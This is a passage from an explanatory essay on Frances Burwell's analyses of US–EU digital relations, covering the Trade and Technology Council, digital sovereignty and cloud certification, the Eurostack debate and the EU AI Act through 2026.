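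Burwell and Rodríguez concluded that the TTC worked best on new subjects where nobody had to change a law, but that the businesses whose support it needed wanted it to deal with existing regulation. They recommended that it treat AI as a test of whether the two sides could agree on compatible definitions, and that it supervise the task forces handling major disputes. They also wanted more work on cybersecurity, one or two ambitious projects on subjects such as low-orbit satellites, and an effort to bring in other governments.

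The advice on AI was hard to carry out. They expected the AI Act negotiations to leave little or no room for changes by mid-2023, so a shared definition would mostly have meant the US accepting the EU's. Burwell still saw value in the forum. In her essay in *Transatlantic Horizons* (Fried, Fleck and colleagues, 2024), she asked the next US administration to keep a revamped TTC or something similar, and to cooperate more on AI standards.

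### Smaller forums under Trump

Burwell gave up on that hope once Trump returned. In her March 2025 paper on transatlantic deals, Burwell wrote that Biden had accepted the TTC partly just to show that the relationship with the EU mattered. Trump had no such aim, and the forum had taken up a lot of cabinet members' time. She expected three smaller kinds of consultation instead:

- Working-level talks on a single problem, which would stop once officials had solved it.
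- Existing technical dialogues, such as the one between financial regulators. Some would survive, but they would probably meet less often and cover less.
- Separate political dialogues on energy, China and cybersecurity, in which cabinet members and commissioners would meet about once a year.

In 2021 Burwell argued against dividing digital policy into silos. In 2025 she thought separate talks would probably achieve more than a body like the TTC, given the Trump administration's hostility to the EU. This was a judgement about what Trump would accept, and separate talks would not allow the bargaining across subjects that she had wanted from a Digital Council.

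ITIF was harsher about the TTC. Its June 2026 paper, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, grouped the TTC with the failed trade talks of the 2010s as efforts that "ended in different states of failure after reams of meetings". ITIF's main concern was the DMA, which it considers discriminatory, and it wanted Washington to prepare a trade investigation in case negotiation failed. Its view of the DMA is close to that of Burwell and Rodríguez. The paper did not assess the TTC's work on AI or export controls, so it is a weaker guide to the forum's whole record.

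By then the US and the EU had begun discussing the DMA. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in April 2026 that these were the first such discussions, although Burwell and Rodríguez had reported that ministers raised the law at TTC meetings without putting it on the formal agenda. Talks on one contested law resemble the single-issue consultations that Burwell had forecast. But she had not expected them to cover competition policy, because she doubted that the administration would discuss it with the EU while Trump was attacking European fines on American companies.

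## Digital sovereignty and the EU's AI Act

American threats against the DSA and the DMA in 2025 gave many Europeans another reason to want digital sovereignty, the aim of making Europe less dependent on others and giving it more control in the digital world. The term has no agreed definition. Burwell has written three reports on it with Kenneth Propp, an international lawyer who was legal counselor at the US Mission to the EU from 2011 to 2015. Burwell and Propp accept that the EU may regulate its own market, but they worry that it might use sovereignty as a reason to shut out foreign companies, especially American ones.

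### Three reports with Kenneth Propp

Burwell and Propp (2020), in *The European Union and the search for digital sovereignty*, asked whether pursuing digital sovereignty would lead to a "Fortress Europe". Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission had been in office for about six months and had published more plans than laws. Thierry Breton, its commissioner for the internal market, denied that the idea was protectionist but had also said that European companies should have priority in using European data. Burwell and Propp expected the new rules to be less harmful than some people feared. They also doubted that rules would make Europe a leader in data, because its start-ups lacked capital and still faced different laws in each country. Google, which sells cloud services in Europe, helped fund the Atlantic Council programme that published the report.

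In *Digital Sovereignty in Practice*, Burwell and Propp (2022) found that EU policy combined support for European technology, an ambition to set global rules, and limits on foreign companies in the European market. They concluded that the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the draft AI Act did not explicitly discriminate. The DMA had first seemed to target only American platforms, but legislators widened its scope, and Burwell and Propp expected it to cover some European and Chinese companies too.

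Burwell and Propp were more worried about pending rules on industrial data, cybersecurity and cloud services, some of which could exclude foreign companies. EU policy made little distinction between companies from allied countries and those from authoritarian ones. If other governments copied the EU and made access to their markets depend on following their rules, the digital world would split into blocs, and the United States and the EU might end up in different ones. They mentioned a complaint to the World Trade Organization as one possible American response, but preferred talks in the US–EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC).

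In *Digital sovereignty*, Burwell and Propp (2026) wrote that Europeans had moved from debating whether to limit foreign companies to debating how many limits to impose, of what kind and in which sectors. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made Europeans more aware of their dependence on others, and Trump's return had led even committed supporters of the transatlantic relationship to question whether the US was reliable. In 2020 the argument over untrustworthy suppliers had mainly been about Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, but by 2026 it was also about American companies. The TTC was no longer available as a remedy, so Burwell and Propp offered seven guidelines, in most of which they asked the EU to keep its restrictions narrow.

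### What the terms mean

Burwell and Propp think the lack of a definition inflames the argument, because everyone can define sovereignty to suit their own case. The 2026 report separates several terms that people often confuse:

- Strategic autonomy is Europe's ability to act more independently in defence and foreign policy. Apart from some defence funding, it has led to few major laws.
- Technological sovereignty means relying less on others for important technologies, including solar panels, batteries and semiconductors. The EU pursues it mainly through industrial policy.
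- Digital sovereignty mostly concerns the online world and the companies that operate there. The GDPR, the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act all belong under this heading.
- Data sovereignty is the part of digital sovereignty that deals with control over data from Europe. It began with personal data and now includes industrial data, such as readings from connected machines.
- Cloud sovereignty concerns where Europeans' data is stored, who runs the servers, and which foreign authorities can get access to it.

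In 2020 they treated digital sovereignty as a wider term than technological sovereignty, because it covered regulation as well as infrastructure and innovation. By 2026 they treated technological sovereignty as wider in one respect, because the EU now applied it to green technology too.

A policy can meet one of these aims without meeting another. An American company can satisfy a rule about data location by keeping a customer's data in Frankfurt. But under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, US authorities investigating a crime can still order the company to hand the data over. Several EU countries, including Belgium, give their own authorities similar powers over data held abroad.

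### Europe's dependence on American companies

In 2021 three American companies held 65 percent of the EU's cloud market, and EU-based companies held less than 16 percent. Burwell and Propp take these figures from the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. They also cite a European Parliament committee's estimate that the EU relies on other countries for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property.

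Some Europeans fear a "kill switch", meaning an order from Washington that would make American cloud companies stop serving Europe. Burwell and Propp consider this unlikely, but they say the fear grew after early 2025, when the Trump administration briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and reportedly threatened to cut off the country's access to Starlink, the satellite internet network. Microsoft responded to European customers' fears by promising to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services, but a lawsuit would not necessarily keep the services running while judges considered the case.

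Replacing the American companies would be difficult. In 2019, France and Germany announced GAIA-X, a project to connect European cloud providers. By 2026 it had mostly produced standards and labels and had done little to change the market. Draghi thought it was too late for the EU to develop systematic challengers to the large American providers.

### When to restrict foreign suppliers

Burwell and Propp accept that the EU has the right to regulate its own market, and they think some American officials have been wrong to deny it. But they argue that broad limits on foreign companies would leave Europeans with more expensive and less capable services. This would affect far more than the technology industry, because banks, factories and hospitals all use cloud services and, increasingly, AI. Draghi had already blamed much of Europe's lower productivity on its failure to exploit the internet.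 Burwell and Propp do not estimate what sovereignty requirements would cost, so their argument is a stronger case for caution about such requirements than for any particular limit.

Burwell and Propp accept two reasons for such requirements: national security, and the need for a home-grown capability where the economy could not cope without one. They would apply these reasons to particular functions instead of whole industries. For each function, officials would ask what would happen if the service failed or someone broke into it, and would restrict suppliers only if the damage would spread across society and the economy. Even then, Burwell and Propp usually prefer a list of trusted vendors, open to suppliers of any nationality that meet security criteria. They would keep ownership limits for rare cases such as classified defence work.

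The difference is clearest in a government's choice of cloud supplier. Suppose a health ministry needs cloud services for a website listing clinic opening hours and for a system that shares patients' records between emergency departments.

The ministry might require a certificate from SecNumCloud, France's security scheme for cloud providers. The scheme restricts foreign ownership and requires suppliers to be "immune to any extra-EU regulation". An American company remains subject to the CLOUD Act, so it could not qualify by storing the data in France or improving its encryption. The ministry would have to reject it even if it offered the most secure service. If the ministry applied the same rule to both contracts, it would also have fewer suppliers for a public list of opening hours.

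FedRAMP, the US government's system for approving cloud services, has low, moderate and high levels of certification. The criteria become stricter at each level, but foreign companies can obtain certification. Individual US agencies can add requirements, as the intelligence agencies do for classified work. Under a European version, a website might need only the low level, while patient records would need the high one. An American supplier could compete for both contracts if its security was good enough.

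Burwell and Propp think the EU could learn from FedRAMP because it matches its requirements to the risk. However, FedRAMP does not solve the problem that SecNumCloud addresses, which is that a supplier with excellent security may still have to obey an order from its own government. The US government seldom has to worry about this when it buys from American companies, but a European version would need a separate test for foreign control.

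The EU already has criteria that could serve as such a test. Its 2020 guidance on 5G networks considers how close a supplier is to a foreign government, whether that government is democratically accountable, whether its country has a data protection agreement with the EU, and whether the government can put pressure on the EU. Burwell and Propp would use similar criteria to choose trusted vendors, and they suggest NATO membership as a possible basis for a trusted group in cybersecurity. American companies would do well on most of the EU's criteria. The one about pressure is harder for them to meet, because the Trump administration had already used tariffs against the EU for that purpose.

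EU members have disagreed about this choice for years. A draft European cloud certificate, leaked in 2023, included ownership limits similar to France's for the most sensitive government contracts. Some European companies, especially in finance, objected that foreign providers offered better security. In 2024, Belgium proposed a compromise without the ownership limits, but the EU's cybersecurity agency had not issued the final measure by January 2026.

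The Commission was then preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would speed up permits for data centres and give start-ups more computing power. Burwell and Propp expected it to also set EU-wide conditions for cloud providers. They did not yet know whether the Commission would base these conditions on risk or on ownership, and the proposal had reportedly been delayed to the first quarter of 2026. Their report therefore advises on how to write the law rather than assessing its text.

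### The case for a Eurostack

Supporters of a "Eurostack" want European companies to be able to provide every layer of digital infrastructure, from cables and computing hardware to software and cloud services. They see dependence on foreign suppliers as a danger in itself, because a supplier that passes every security test could still have to withdraw if its government changed its policy. Some also think European technology companies could catch up, given enough time and support.

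Burwell and Propp reply that Europe lacks strong companies in cloud services, AI and search, so an exclusively European system could be inferior and leave the continent further behind. Companies protected from foreign competition may also struggle to compete abroad. This is a good argument against excluding foreign companies from most of the market, but it does not remove the danger that a foreign service could be suddenly withdrawn. A slower European system might be worth having for an emergency service if the foreign one could be cut off.

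Their own rule allows for that, so the disagreement is largely about how many functions are important enough. Many advocates of sovereignty also reject complete self-sufficiency. A report from IE University in Spain calls digital sovereignty indispensable and recommends support for European competitors in cloud services, computing and AI, but says this does not imply "technological autarky". Some European companies that signed a 2025 letter supporting a Eurostack asked for help to build it without limits on foreign companies. The EU could pay for European alternatives and still let ministries buy American services.

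### The dispute with Washington

The Trump administration objected even to European rules that applied to American companies without excluding anyone. In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations it considered discriminatory. The July 2025 trade deal did not settle the matter, and that November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in EU digital rules.

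The Commission continued to enforce those rules in 2025. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA in April, and the social network X €120 million under the DSA in December. It was also investigating Chinese companies, including Temu and TikTok, which counts against the claim that it enforced the rules only against American companies.

The dispute over the DSA was also about free speech. American courts allow governments to restrict much less speech than many European courts do, and Republicans accused the EU of censoring political opinions. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States over their work on content moderation, including Breton, who had helped design the DSA. Burwell and Propp think the law's lack of definitions leaves it open to abuse, but they do not endorse the charge of censorship.

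They asked both governments to tone down their language. They argued mainly that American hostility had sped up Europe's search for alternatives to American technology, and that the dispute could endanger a trading relationship worth about $1.5 trillion a year.

ITIF, by contrast, wanted Washington to be ready to retaliate if talks failed. In Burwell and Propp's view, such pressure may only strengthen the Europeans who want to exclude American companies. Years of talks had not stopped the EU from passing the laws, as ITIF could point out, but by the end of 2025 threats had not made the EU repeal them either.

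### Burwell on the AI Act

Burwell's interest in European AI rules goes back to the 2020 report. At the time, she and Propp called the Commission's first outline of the rules "nuanced and modest", but warned that much could change as the law took shape. In 2022 they noted that foreign AI products would have to pass an assessment before entering the EU, and that the EU wanted other countries to adopt its standards.

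In June 2023, after the European Parliament voted for its version of the law, Burwell called the act the only serious attempt so far to legislate on AI, writing in the Atlantic Council's *The world's regulatory superpower is taking on a regulatory nightmare* (2023). She gave three examples of what could go wrong with AI. A biased system could wrongly accuse thousands of people of welfare fraud, as had happened in the Netherlands. Someone could release a fake video of a candidate just before an election. A government could use AI to track its citizens and look for signs of disloyalty.

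All three examples involve errors or misuse by people and institutions. She did not discuss the possibility that an advanced system might act against its developers' wishes, which concerns many AI safety researchers. She described the AI Act as above all "a law about transparency and redress", meaning that people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to appeal to a human if it makes a decision about them. She expected regulators to have trouble examining algorithms while protecting companies' trade secrets.

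Negotiators agreed on the final law that December, and the Council published separate comments by Burwell, Brookie and colleagues in *Experts react*. Burwell welcomed the move from voluntary guidelines to "real rules, backed up with serious potential fines". She thought the act drew a line between governments that wanted to protect citizens from abuses of AI and those that wanted to use AI to strengthen the state. In the same collection, Konstantinos Komaitis, another fellow at the Council, gave a reason to doubt that the line was so clear. He feared that European governments could use the law's exceptions for the police and national security to carry out mass surveillance.

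Castro (2023) of ITIF raised a more basic objection in *EU Clinches Deal on Landmark AI Act*, saying the EU should have waited until it better understood what it was regulating, because bad laws are usually harder to fix than technology. Burwell acknowledged that many questions about implementation remained but did not see them as a reason to wait.

Burwell also interviewed the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the law. The Atlantic Council released her interview with one of them, Brando Benifei, as *What's the significance of the EU's AI Act?* on 6 July 2023. According to the Council's summary, they discussed why the EU wanted to regulate AI, what companies would have to do, which issues would dominate the negotiations, how ChatGPT had changed the Parliament's thinking, and how regulation affects innovation.

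After the December agreement, she interviewed Benifei again, along with his colleague Dragoș Tudorache. The Atlantic Council lists questions about the law's main achievement, the hardest compromise, facial recognition, innovation in Europe and the law's influence abroad. Its summaries of the two interviews do not include the guests' answers. Burwell or the programme's producers thought these topics worth discussing, but the questions are not evidence of her own views.

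In December 2023 Burwell wrote that the United States and the EU were "headed in the same direction" on AI, because President Biden's executive order had similar aims to the AI Act. That judgement became out of date when Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. In March 2025 she listed AI as a subject on which the two sides might be far apart. She expected talks on such subjects to be less productive unless both governments made a concrete pledge to reduce their differences.

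On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a digital omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. It would delay the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026, until the relevant guidance was ready. It would also amend the GDPR, partly to make it easier to train AI. Burwell and Propp linked these changes to the EU's wish for a more competitive economy. They expected large American companies to benefit too, but noted that simpler rules left open the question of how far Europe should rely on those companies.

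The Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to revise the act in May 2026, according to an opinion article from the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation. A provisional agreement needs formal approval from both before it becomes law.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and restrict their access to the European market, according to The Next Web (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Several of the leading providers are American, so any large fine could add to the dispute over the DSA and the DMA.
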